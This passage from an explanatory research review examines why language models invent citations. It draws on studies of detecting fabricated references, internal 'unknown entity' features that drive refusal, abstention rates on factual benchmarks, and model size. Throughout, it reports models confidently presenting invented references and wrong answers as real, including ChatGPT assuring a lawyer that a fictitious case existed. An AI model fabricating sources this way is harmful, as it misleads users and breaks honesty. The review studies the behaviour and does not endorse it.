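These models were answering questions, not comparing answers, so the experiment does not show how much a fake reference would change an answer's score. It does make it less likely that all models are biased towards citations. The effect of an invented reference on an AI judge probably depends on the model, as the effect of extra citations did in the SciArena comparisons.

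AI judges were also poor substitutes for researchers in general. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested 14 configurations of models, most of them from 2025, on 2,000 comparisons with a clear human choice. The best, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the researchers 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Newer models may agree more often, but even a judge that predicted researchers' votes perfectly would repeat any mistakes they made by not checking citations. Hou and colleagues recommend giving AI judges tools to open the cited documents, which would let them check a reference instead of judging it by how it looks.

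## Whether models can tell that they do not know

A chat model can avoid inventing a citation by declining to give one, but to decline at the right moments it needs a signal, some measurable difference between the references it recalls and the ones it makes up. This difference might appear in the model's internal activity or in its answers to other questions.

If a model has no signal that distinguishes real references from invented ones, its lack of knowledge is enough to explain why it invents them. Suppose 47 of every 100 references a model writes are invented, and it has no such signal. If it declines half of all requests at random, it loses half of its real references along with half of the invented ones. 47% of its remaining citations are still invented, and it could stop inventing them only by declining every request.

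If a model has a signal that it does not know the answer but answers anyway, something other than a missing signal must explain why. Raters' preferences could be the cause, but so could sample answers and benchmarks that reward guessing. Training may also never have connected the signal to the model's output. Finding such a signal is therefore consistent with the rater-reward account but does not confirm it.

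### Asking for the authors

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on references in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023). They drew 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science and asked six models for the titles of five existing references on each topic, or 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for it found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each one's judgments matched the Bing results for at least 99.

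GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and GPT-3 73.6%. The chat versions of Llama 2 invented 66.2% (70 billion parameters), 76.7% (13 billion) and 68.3% (7 billion). The prompt asked for five titles and nothing else, which gave the models little opportunity to abstain.

The team then asked each model about the titles it had generated. The direct questions had three wordings. The first asked only whether the work exists, the second added that a language model had produced the reference, and the third also supplied other references for comparison. Each model answered ten times, and the title's score was the share of "yes" answers. The indirect question asked who wrote the work. Each model answered it three times in separate sessions and then estimated how much the lists of names overlapped. Agrawal and colleagues took this idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately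 and compare their stories.

When asked repeatedly who wrote a work, the models often named different authors each time if it was invented and the same authors if it was real. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so guessing gives 0.5. For GPT-4, the AUC was 0.878 for the author question and 0.887 for the plainest direct question. The author question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2. Combining both kinds of question worked best for every model, but no method was effective for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama 2 models.

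Agrawal and colleagues also list the author scores for 30 invented and 30 real titles from each of two models. GPT-4's answers had no overlap for 26 invented titles and two real ones, and ChatGPT's had none for 23 invented titles and eight real ones. Some of these zeros were admissions of ignorance, because a reply such as "I could not find a specific reference" also counted as no overlap.

The rare-knowledge account predicts this pattern. The same spread of probability over plausible names that makes an invented reference likely also makes it detectable.

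The check fails when a title strongly suggests particular authors. GPT-4 invented the book *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also reject a real paper if the model recalls its title but not its authors. Direct questions tended to fail on invented titles that sounded plausible, such as those of surveys. ChatGPT failed in this way when it told Schwartz that *Varghese* was a real case.

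### How many real references a refusal costs

We can use the published scores to estimate roughly what a model would lose by refusing more often. Suppose ChatGPT and GPT-4 each get 100 requests for one reference. At the rates Agrawal and colleagues found, ChatGPT would write about 40 real references and 60 invented ones, and GPT-4 about 53 and 47. A program then queries the model three times for each reference's authors and passes on the reference only if the answers agree closely enough.

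| Agreement required | ChatGPT: real | ChatGPT: invented | GPT-4: real | GPT-4: invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the model never refuses) | 40 | 60 | 53 | 47 |
| Above 0 | 29 | 14 | 49 | 6 |
| At least 0.5 | 23 | 2 | 37 | 5 |
| 1 (full agreement) | 15 | 2 | 34 | 2 |

The first step removes 41 of GPT-4's invented references and only four real ones. Its invention rate per request falls from 47% to 6%, even though the model has learned nothing new. ChatGPT loses more real references because its signal is weaker, with 11 removed along with 46 invented ones. Later steps lose more real references for each invented one they remove. When ChatGPT's cut-off rises from 0.5 to 1, it loses eight more real references and removes no more invented ones. The lower rows are uncertain, though, because each invented title in the samples stands for about two references in the table.

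Whether a check is worth the real references it rejects depends on the scoring. If a real reference earns 1 point and an invented one carries no penalty, GPT-4 scores 53 by never refusing and 49 with the mildest check, so even a good signal does not help. If an invented reference loses 4 points, GPT-4 scores −135 without the check and 25 with it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Agrawal and colleagues needed several extra answers to detect an invention. Other researchers have looked for a signal inside the model before it answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

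Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature was active almost only on names the model knew, such as LeBron James, and another almost only on names it didn't know, such as Wilson Brown, an invented player. Both features distinguished known from unknown names for all four types of entity tested. The feature for unknown names was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training text ended.

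Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether changing these features affects refusal. They used 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 already refused to answer. When they strengthened the feature for unknown names, the model refused almost all of them. When they altered the model's parameters so that it could no longer use that feature, refusals dropped sharply. Strengthening the feature for known names reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it made the model answer a question about Wilson Brown with made-up facts. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1. The changes were also large, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, so the results show that the features can affect refusal but not how much they usually do.

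These features came from the base model but changed refusals in the chat model. So the signal forms in pretraining, and post-training seems to have connected it to refusal. This matters to the dispute because a base model that invents a reference may already contain a signal that the name is unfamiliar. Google included examples of refusal in Gemma 2's post-training to reduce made-up answers. A developer that rewarded guessing instead might leave the signal unconnected to refusal.

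Researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the model simply continued text, it completed a sentence about the sport played by an unknown person, Michael Batkin, with "Pickleball". As a chat assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The researchers traced the apology to "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features, which suppress the default, and the model answers. When the researchers artificially activated these familiarity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. Some other interventions did not work as expected. For example, activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

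The researchers then tried the same analysis on requests for papers. The model said it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. When asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, who is famous, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper by other people. The familiarity features were weakly active for Karpathy's name, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused. Apparently the name was familiar enough to stop the model from refusing, even though it could not recall a paper by him.

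In Karpathy's case the model misattributed a real work, but the same mechanism could produce an invented citation. A researcher's name often appears far more often in the training text than any of her titles, so the name could switch off the refusal, and the model would then make up a title. If this is common, models should invent citations most often for moderately well-known authors, because they refuse for obscure authors and recall real papers for famous ones. GPT-3.5's apparent refusals to quote from obscure court cases fit that prediction.

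Many requests for citations do not name an author or a work. Schwartz asked for case law on a point about bankruptcy and the Montreal Convention, both familiar subjects. If unfamiliar names trigger a refusal, such a request contains nothing to trigger one. The first unfamiliar name appears when the model writes one, after it has started to answer.

Evidence from interventions is stronger than evidence that a signal merely accompanies errors.

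| Finding | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- |
| A feature for unknown names causes refusals in Gemma 2 | Intervention |
| Familiarity features switch off refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Intervention, on a few prompts |
| A familiar name led Claude 3.5 Haiku to credit a paper to the wrong author | Intervention, on one prompt |
| An "uncertainty" feature helps predict wrong answers in an earlier Gemma model | Correlation |
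| Models give less consistent authors for invented references | Correlation |
| Half-familiar authors often lead models to invent papers | Untested inference |

The uncertainty feature is the most relevant to answers a model should have withheld. On ordinary text, it is active in passages about undisclosed or unknown facts. Ferrando and colleagues removed every refusal from their data and compared only right and wrong answers. The feature's activity just before the answer separated the two with an AUC of 0.73, so some information about the coming error was present when the model answered. They did not report testing whether changing this feature would make the model refuse.

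### Models with similar knowledge and different refusals

If models can use such signals, two models with about the same knowledge could have very different error rates. In an article accompanying their paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%.

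GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and still got 22% right. o4-mini got 24% right, but if it had declined 52% of the questions at random, it would have got only about 12% right. GPT-5-thinking-mini must therefore have had some usable signal that led it to decline mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly. The two models may differ in many ways besides their willingness to decline, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of training made the difference.

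Newer models vary in the same way. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests how well models recall facts and whether they abstain when they cannot. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test, calculates an index by subtracting the percentage of questions answered incorrectly from the percentage answered correctly, so abstentions count as 0. In spring 2026, it reported an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20 for GPT-5.5, which implies that the model answered 37% of the questions incorrectly. It reported an index of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and, in an earlier ranking, an accuracy of 55%, which implies that about 22% were answered incorrectly. By September, it reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43.

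The last column of the table shows wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined. This is the closest equivalent to *a* for factual questions. The AA-Omniscience figures are calculated from rounded scores and may be off by a point or two.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Answered when it lacked the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
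| GPT-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | AA-Omniscience | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | AA-Omniscience | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Gemini but was more likely to answer when it lacked the right answer. A model can get better at recalling facts without getting better at declining questions it can't answer, and larger models sometimes decline to answer fewer questions.

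A model can get a low figure in the last column by declining questions, and one that declined every question would score 0%. In September, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in the very small MiniCPM5-1B. Still, Kalai and colleagues argue that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in the language, while a model that has learned some must judge each question separately.

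These tests use factual questions with one right answer, so they don't measure how often the models would invent references. A request for any suitable paper on a topic has more acceptable answers, and it may also give a model fewer cues to decline.

### Calibration before and after preference training

Preference training could also make the signal itself less accurate. The best-known evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

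Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, but reinforcement learning has no comparable pressure. Suppose option A has a 60% chance of being right, option B has 40%, and a right answer earns 1 point. A model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average. One that always picks A earns 0.6. Training on the reward therefore pushes the probability of picking A towards 100%, although A is wrong 40% of the time.

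A model's confidence can be poorly calibrated and still help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model might give 99% to answers that are right 80% of the time and 90% to answers that are right 40% of the time. Both numbers are far too high, but a cut-off at 95% would still separate the better answers from the worse ones. The AUC depends only on how the answers are ranked. Agrawal and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that had already been through preference training, and its answers still separated most real references from invented ones.

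GPT-4's charts are more than three years old and cover only multiple-choice questions with options A to D. They support the claim that preference training can distort a model's probabilities, but they do not show that it makes a model invent references.

### Wrong answers without a warning

Users of a chat assistant normally see its wording, which may contain a hedge such as "I think" or "might", but not its probabilities. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how well unprompted hedges mark errors in five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each model answered 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

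Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, ranging from 60.8% to 82.5% across the models. Most of these unhedged answers were plain statements, and only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging.

The models hedged more often when they were wrong. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. But the AUC was only 0.56, barely better than guessing. GPT-4 did much better when Agrawal and colleagues asked it for authors, although the models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

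The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. On complete questions they abstained only 1.7% of the time, although 39.1% of their answers were wrong. They seem to have detected missing information in the question far more often than they acted on gaps in their own knowledge. An invented citation usually reflects a failure to act on such a gap, since a request for a paper on heart failure, for example, is clear.

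### A signal that the model may not be able to use

The model may not be able to use a signal that researchers can read. Agrawal and colleagues already had the title and could compare several answers from separate sessions, but the model has none of those answers when it starts to write a reference. Ferrando and colleagues found their uncertainty feature by comparing answers they had already marked as right or wrong, and such a pattern may not affect what the model writes next. When they asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it leaned towards "Yes", even though its internal features distinguished known from unknown names.

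If the sceptic is right, a model may invent references because it cannot act on the signal, and we don't need raters to explain its answers. The experiments on refusal count against the strongest version of this objection. Removing the feature for unknown names made Gemma 2 refuse less, so the model had been using it. GPT-5-thinking-mini must also have had some usable signal to decline so selectively. There is also evidence that models can report on their internal states to a limited extent. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity. In some cases, the model noticed the concept and named it correctly. But noticing an inserted concept is a different task from noticing that no real paper matches a half-written title.

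The objection is strongest when a request names only a topic, because the model may get no useful signal until it has written most of a reference. It could still use a late signal if developers let it draft a reference, check it and delete it if necessary before answering. Agrawal and colleagues call their own version of this check impractically expensive. Asking GPT-4 about authors took about 580 tokens (pieces of text) per title, and that was only part of the check. Training that rewards abstention tests the objection more directly, because it can work only if the model has a signal it can learn to use.

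## Whether larger and newer models invent less

If models invent citations because they can't recall real ones, larger models should invent fewer, since they can retain more of their training data. Improvement should be quick for well-known works but slow for the rarest, which appear so seldom that even a large model retains little about them. If the cause is instead that raters reward citations without checking them, there is no reason to expect size alone to solve the problem. A larger model that has learned to name a source whenever an answer seems to need one will still name one, and its inventions may be more convincing because it writes better.

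These predictions overlap because the invention rate depends on both *u*, how often recall fails, and *a*, how often the model then writes a reference anyway. A larger model with a lower *u* invents less even if raters have pushed *a* close to 1, so a falling rate fits both accounts. Measuring whether *a* changes with size is more informative, especially in models that no rater has scored.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

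The best-known early comparison is *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023). In April 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a short paper on each of 42 topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They requested at least five scholarly sources per paper, then searched databases, library catalogues and publishers' websites for all 636 cited works.

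| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations | 222 | 414 |
| Invented citations | 121 (55%) | 74 (18%) |
| Citations of real works | 101 | 340 |
| Real works cited with a substantive error | 43% | 24% |
| Journal articles: share invented | 73% of 128 | 18% of 255 |
| Book chapters: share invented | 70% of 10 | 70% of 23 |

GPT-4 gave almost twice as many references as the earlier model, and more than three times as many real ones. It almost certainly recalled more works, which means a lower *u*, because a model that had only become more willing to leave out works it could not recall would have given fewer references. But because GPT-4's reference lists were longer, the number of invented references per paper fell proportionally less than the percentage invented, from 2.9 to 1.8.

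Citations to book chapters did not improve. A chapter usually gets fewer mentions than its book, so this may reflect the slow gains that the rare-knowledge account predicts for rare works. However, 33 chapters are too few to be sure.

### Ten models and 69,557 references

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) compared ten commercial models on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language AI. Naser's software searched three bibliographic databases for each of the 69,557 references the models produced. It scored each reference out of 100 for similarity to the best match, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The main results count every reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated, which gives rates from 11.4% to 56.8%.

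| Model | References | Below 80 | Below 65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
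| Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The main rates overstate how often models invent references. Of the references that Naser calls hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and a model with web search confirmed that 71 of 75 such references were real works. Most references in this range are therefore partly wrong citations, or correct ones that the software failed to match. The last column excludes this range and comes closer to the rate of invention, though it still includes some garbled versions of real titles.

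The rates also combine two tasks, listing at least eight papers from memory and choosing five from a list in the prompt. Judging by the numbers of topics, repeats and responses, each model answered 606 prompts of each kind, so it could have copied up to 3,030 references from the lists.

In Naser's results, 74.1% of references scored below 80 when the prompt asked for recent advances, and 55.0% did when it asked for seminal papers. Yet the overall rate is 41.7%, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. The two higher rates most likely cover only the papers that models listed from memory, while the overall rate also includes the papers they copied, most of which were real.

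All ten models did 12 to 24 percentage points worse on recent papers than on seminal ones. This fits the rare-knowledge account, because recent papers have had less time to collect mentions. A newer model can therefore do better on recent papers than an older model of the same size simply because its training text ends later.

### Larger siblings and a newer Haiku

Naser compared two pairs of models from the same family, and in both pairs the larger model had the lower rate of invented citations. The rate was 11.4% for GPT-5-mini and 23.3% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and 33.5% for Llama 4 Maverick and 49.4% for the smaller Scout. The order is the same in the last column of the table.

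However, the GPT-5 pair is weak evidence about memory because both models gave far fewer references than the others. Each model received 606 requests for at least eight papers. If they chose five papers from every list, only 525 of GPT-5-mini's references and 263 of GPT-5-nano's came from memory. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained these models to cite only when their confidence is high, in which case their low rates partly reflect a low *a*. But the references GPT-5-mini gave from memory may have been poor. 406 of its references scored below 80, and if all of them came from memory, they would make up 77% of the 525. GPT-5-nano had 767 references below 80, more than the 263 it would have given from memory, which means that many of the 767 would have to come from the lists.

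Both Llama models gave more than 8,000 references, so comparing them is more useful. If every reference they copied was correct, about 19% of the references Maverick gave from memory scored below 65, compared with about 27% of Scout's. The rare-knowledge account predicts a lower rate for Maverick because it is the larger model, but this is only one pair, and Meta may have post-trained the two models differently.

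Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini had a much lower rate than GPT-4o-mini, though the same doubt applies about how many references it gave from memory. Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model from Anthropic, did worse than Haiku 3.5 (56.8% against 48.8%). The gap is smaller in the last column (22.8% against 19.2%).

Naser suggests that Anthropic may have trained Haiku 4.5 on less bibliographic text, that post-training may have made the model cautious in ordinary prose but not about references, or that Anthropic may never have tested it on citations. Haiku 4.5 may also have tried to cite more obscure works. The real papers it named had a median of 362 citations, compared with 743 for Haiku 3.5. Obscure papers are harder to recall, so trying to cite more of them can raise a model's *u* even if its knowledge is unchanged.

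Naser left out the largest models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, so these comparisons apply only to small and mid-sized ones.

### No citations when the prompt forbids them

Naser's control prompts told the models not to cite specific papers, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that requests for citations cause models to invent them, and that models have no intrinsic tendency to do so. The result shows that the models followed the instruction, but not what they would have done if the prompts hadn't mentioned citations.

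The instructions for listing papers from memory required the model to cite only papers it was confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A model that could recall only five could not do both. Most models seem to have supplied close to eight papers per request, so these rates were measured when *a* was high for a reason unrelated to size or raters.

### Whether inventions become more convincing

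Naser trained a classifier to identify hallucinated references from 27 features of their text, such as the number of authors and the length of the title. Its AUC was 0.876, and it averaged 0.834 on references from a model left out of its training data. References in the hallucinated group had fewer authors (1.81 on average, against 2.07) and included "et al." less often (5% against 22%).

These scores may overstate how well a reference's wording shows that it was invented. The real group includes thousands of references that models copied from the supplied lists, and these may be formatted differently from references a model writes from memory. The classifier may therefore have learned, in part, to recognise copied references.

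If larger and newer models invent more convincingly, their references should be harder to classify. This was so in three of the four pairs.

| Pair | AUC for the smaller or older model | AUC for the larger or newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 0.882 | 0.836 |
| GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini | 0.761 | 0.888 |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini | 0.916 | 0.888 |
| Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 | 0.893 | 0.739 |

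The table only weakly supports the idea that better models write more believable invented references. It has only four pairs, and the largest drop is for Haiku 4.5, which was newer but had a higher rate of hallucinated references.

### Size in models that no rater has scored

Researchers can study the effect of size without post-training in small experimental models, but not in commercial ones. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, trained models of 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters only on facts from a Google database. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and the track's title. The researchers then gave a model the subject and relation, and counted its answer as a hallucination if the training data never paired them with that answer.

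This closely resembles recalling a reference, because most of the facts follow no rule and each appears only once per pass through the data. The models also had no way to abstain, so the experiment concerns only *u*.

When trained on the same data, larger models and models that trained for longer hallucinated less. But even on the smallest dataset, with several million facts, the largest models still gave wrong answers about 5% of the time for facts they had seen. To reach that rate, a model had to be about ten times the size that developers usually consider optimal for that amount of training text and go through the data at least 20 times. Developers usually train language models on most of their text only once or a few times. For facts that were not in the training data, every model gave wrong answers at least 50% of the time.

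When Hron and colleagues added more facts to the training data, models of a given size hallucinated more. The effect of size therefore depends on how much a model has to learn. A new model with twice the parameters won't necessarily recall an obscure paper better if its developer has also added many more papers to the training text. Ordinary text repeats well-known facts, which should help models recall famous papers much more than obscure ones.

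The researchers also trained detectors to find the hallucinations, but the detectors did worse on the output of larger models. Part of this may be a statistical effect, because the researchers measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which tends to shrink when there are fewer hallucinations to find.

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, studied what models do when they run out of knowledge. They asked for more answers than exist, for example by starting a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. They also asked for 25 manga by invented artists. Their main comparison used Pythia, a family of eight models of different sizes trained on the same text, with no post-training.

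Small Pythia models mostly repeated answers they had already given, whereas larger models invented new answers. On the questions about made-up people, invented answers rose from about 15% of the output in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. None of the models abstained. Longer pretraining had a similar effect, and so did training on instructions, in most of the other models tested. The chat version of Llama 3 70B was a partial exception because it often stopped early or changed the subject. However, about the same share of the answers it did give was false.

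A small model's tenth repetition of "blue" is not an admission of ignorance, but no reader would mistake it for a new fact. As models grow, more of their failures are plausible answers, which raises *a* in the formula. Raters never scored the Pythia models, so more convincing inventions in larger models are not evidence for the rater-reward account.

### Fewer evasions and more wrong answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found a similar shift in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models were tested on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and editing information, and the researchers sorted each answer as correct, wrong or avoidant.

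The larger and more heavily tuned models were right more often, but they also avoided far fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Among models without any tuning, wrong answers became considerably more common as training computation increased, and they made up a larger share of the responses that were either wrong or avoided the question. Zhou and colleagues call this "ultracrepidarianism", giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. This share of wrong answers is close to *a*, and its rise in untuned models cannot come from raters.

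In untuned models, "avoidance" was mostly text that could not be read as an answer, much like the repetitions in Ivgi and colleagues' experiment. Replies of "I don't know" were more common in the tuned models, but not common enough to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. Not all of the tuning was preference training. The tuned BLOOM models, for example, were tuned only on sample tasks.

Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge the models' answers. Participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could tell were difficult. They caught errors reliably only in easy additions and many anagrams, where checking takes little effort. Raters who judge by reading alone would presumably make the same mistakes. If larger models make more plausible errors, preference training therefore has fewer obvious ones to penalise.

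These models are now old, and Zhou and colleagues excluded models that reason at length or use search. Their findings describe an early trend that later models may not have followed.

### Knowledge and guessing on separate scales

*AA-Omniscience* scores knowledge and guessing separately, so it can be used to check whether larger and newer models invent less. It reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

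Among models with published sizes, accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. According to the launch article for *AA-Omniscience*, for instance, Llama 3.1 405B scored better overall than versions of Kimi K2, a larger model, because it guessed less. Size therefore seems to lower *u* much more reliably than *a*.

The table shows little relationship between the two measures among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its results are not comparable with earlier ones. Two of its figures, the accuracy of Gemini 4 Carbon and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.1, are calculated from rounded scores.

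| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | Original | 16% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Original | 36% | 48% |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Original | 54% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | About 59% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | About 69% |

In the original test, the models in the table that knew more also guessed more. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* puts the model's accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. But it almost always gave an answer even when it didn't know the right one. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had nearly the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of about 49%, so a newer model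 can give far fewer wrong answers without knowing more.

The newest results show that a leading model does not have to guess. Gemini 4 Carbon combined fairly high accuracy with few wrong answers, and Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%. But Argon may also have had less knowledge, or refused more questions it could have answered. It was not among the top three in overall score, which implies that it got at most about 48% of the questions right, some 20 points below Claude Fable 5.1.

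Haiku 4.5 invented citations at the highest rate in Naser's audit but had the lowest hallucination rate of any model when *AA-Omniscience* launched. It answered only 16% of the *AA-Omniscience* questions correctly, so its *u* was high, but it usually abstained when the prompt made clear that it could. When Naser asked for at least eight papers, it mostly supplied them. Comparisons of models on invented citations therefore need to use the same kind of request.

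### Citation tests of recent models

Recent tests of references disagree about whether newer models invent fewer of them. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the model with prompts based on clinical guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons. ChatGPT-5 invented 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%), and fewer than half of its references were correct in every detail. An earlier study found that GPT-4o mini invented 7.9% of 2,556 references. The two studies used different prompts, guidelines and browsing conditions, so the similar rates are only weak evidence that there was little progress.

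Queen and Zou rarely found invented citations in recent models, but even the best model in Topaz and colleagues' test invented a citation in 10.2% of responses.

Much of this difference probably comes from how hard the requests were. A model asked for any five sources on a broad topic can pick famous ones, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for one particular paper, which might be obscure. If larger and newer models mainly improve on works that many documents mention, they should nearly stop inventing citations on the easy task long before they do on the hard one. But the tests used different models and scoring, so nobody has yet compared the two rates of improvement directly.

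### Why size and post-training are hard to separate

Companies usually change several things at once when they release a new model. The model may have more parameters, and its training text may be longer, more recent or better filtered. Its sample answers, raters and reward models may also be new. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is typical. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, and Zhou and colleagues list forms of post-training that GPT-4 had and GPT-3.5 did not, such as reward models based on written rules.

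A single invention rate cannot separate these changes. Suppose an old model has a *u* of 0.5 and an *a* of 0.9, so it invents a citation in 45% of requests, and its successor does so in 15%. The successor might recall far more works, with a *u* of 0.17 and the same *a*. Or it might recall no more works than the old model, with the same *u* but an *a* of 0.3. Counting real references and abstentions as well would distinguish these cases, which is why Walters and Wilder's totals are more informative than their percentages.

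Even a clear drop in *a* would not show what caused it, because ratings, sample answers and benchmarks can all affect *a*. Comparing models from the same family only partly solves this problem, because a developer may tune a small model differently from its flagship. Even the same post-training data may affect models of different sizes differently. A larger model knows more, so the same sample answers train it to state fewer things that it does not know.

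## The same model before and after post-training

Some developers of open models publish a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each stage of training, so researchers can see what each stage changed. If a model invents citations before raters have scored any of its answers, preference training cannot be the only cause, but it may still make the problem worse.

### Invention before preference training

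OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and later also used the name for versions it had tuned to follow instructions. A rate reported for "GPT-3", such as the 73.6% of titles in the study by Agrawal and colleagues, may therefore not describe the base model.

Meta's Galactica is better documented. In *Galactica* (2022), Taylor, Kardas and colleagues describe training it to predict text from a collection made up mostly of 48 million scientific papers and abstracts. About 0.3% of the text was worked tasks, such as questions with answers. The model had no instruction tuning afterwards, and no rater compared its answers.

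In Galactica's training text, special markers enclose every citation, which consists of the paper's title and the first author's surname. To test recall, the researchers gave the model a passage that ended with the opening marker. This all but forced the model to write a reference, so *a*, the chance that it writes one when it cannot recall a suitable work, was close to 1.

| Parameters | Machine-learning concepts (644) | Concepts from other fields (110) | Citations in real papers (1,869) |
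| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 18.5% | 45.5% | 15.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| 30 billion | 44.7% | 66.4% | 31.5% |
| 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |

The percentages are shares of correct citations. In the first two tests, the model had to cite the paper that introduced a concept. In the third, it had to supply the citation used in a passage from a real paper. Accuracy rose with model size in all three tests, as the rare-knowledge account predicts, but the largest version still missed 63% of the citations in real papers.

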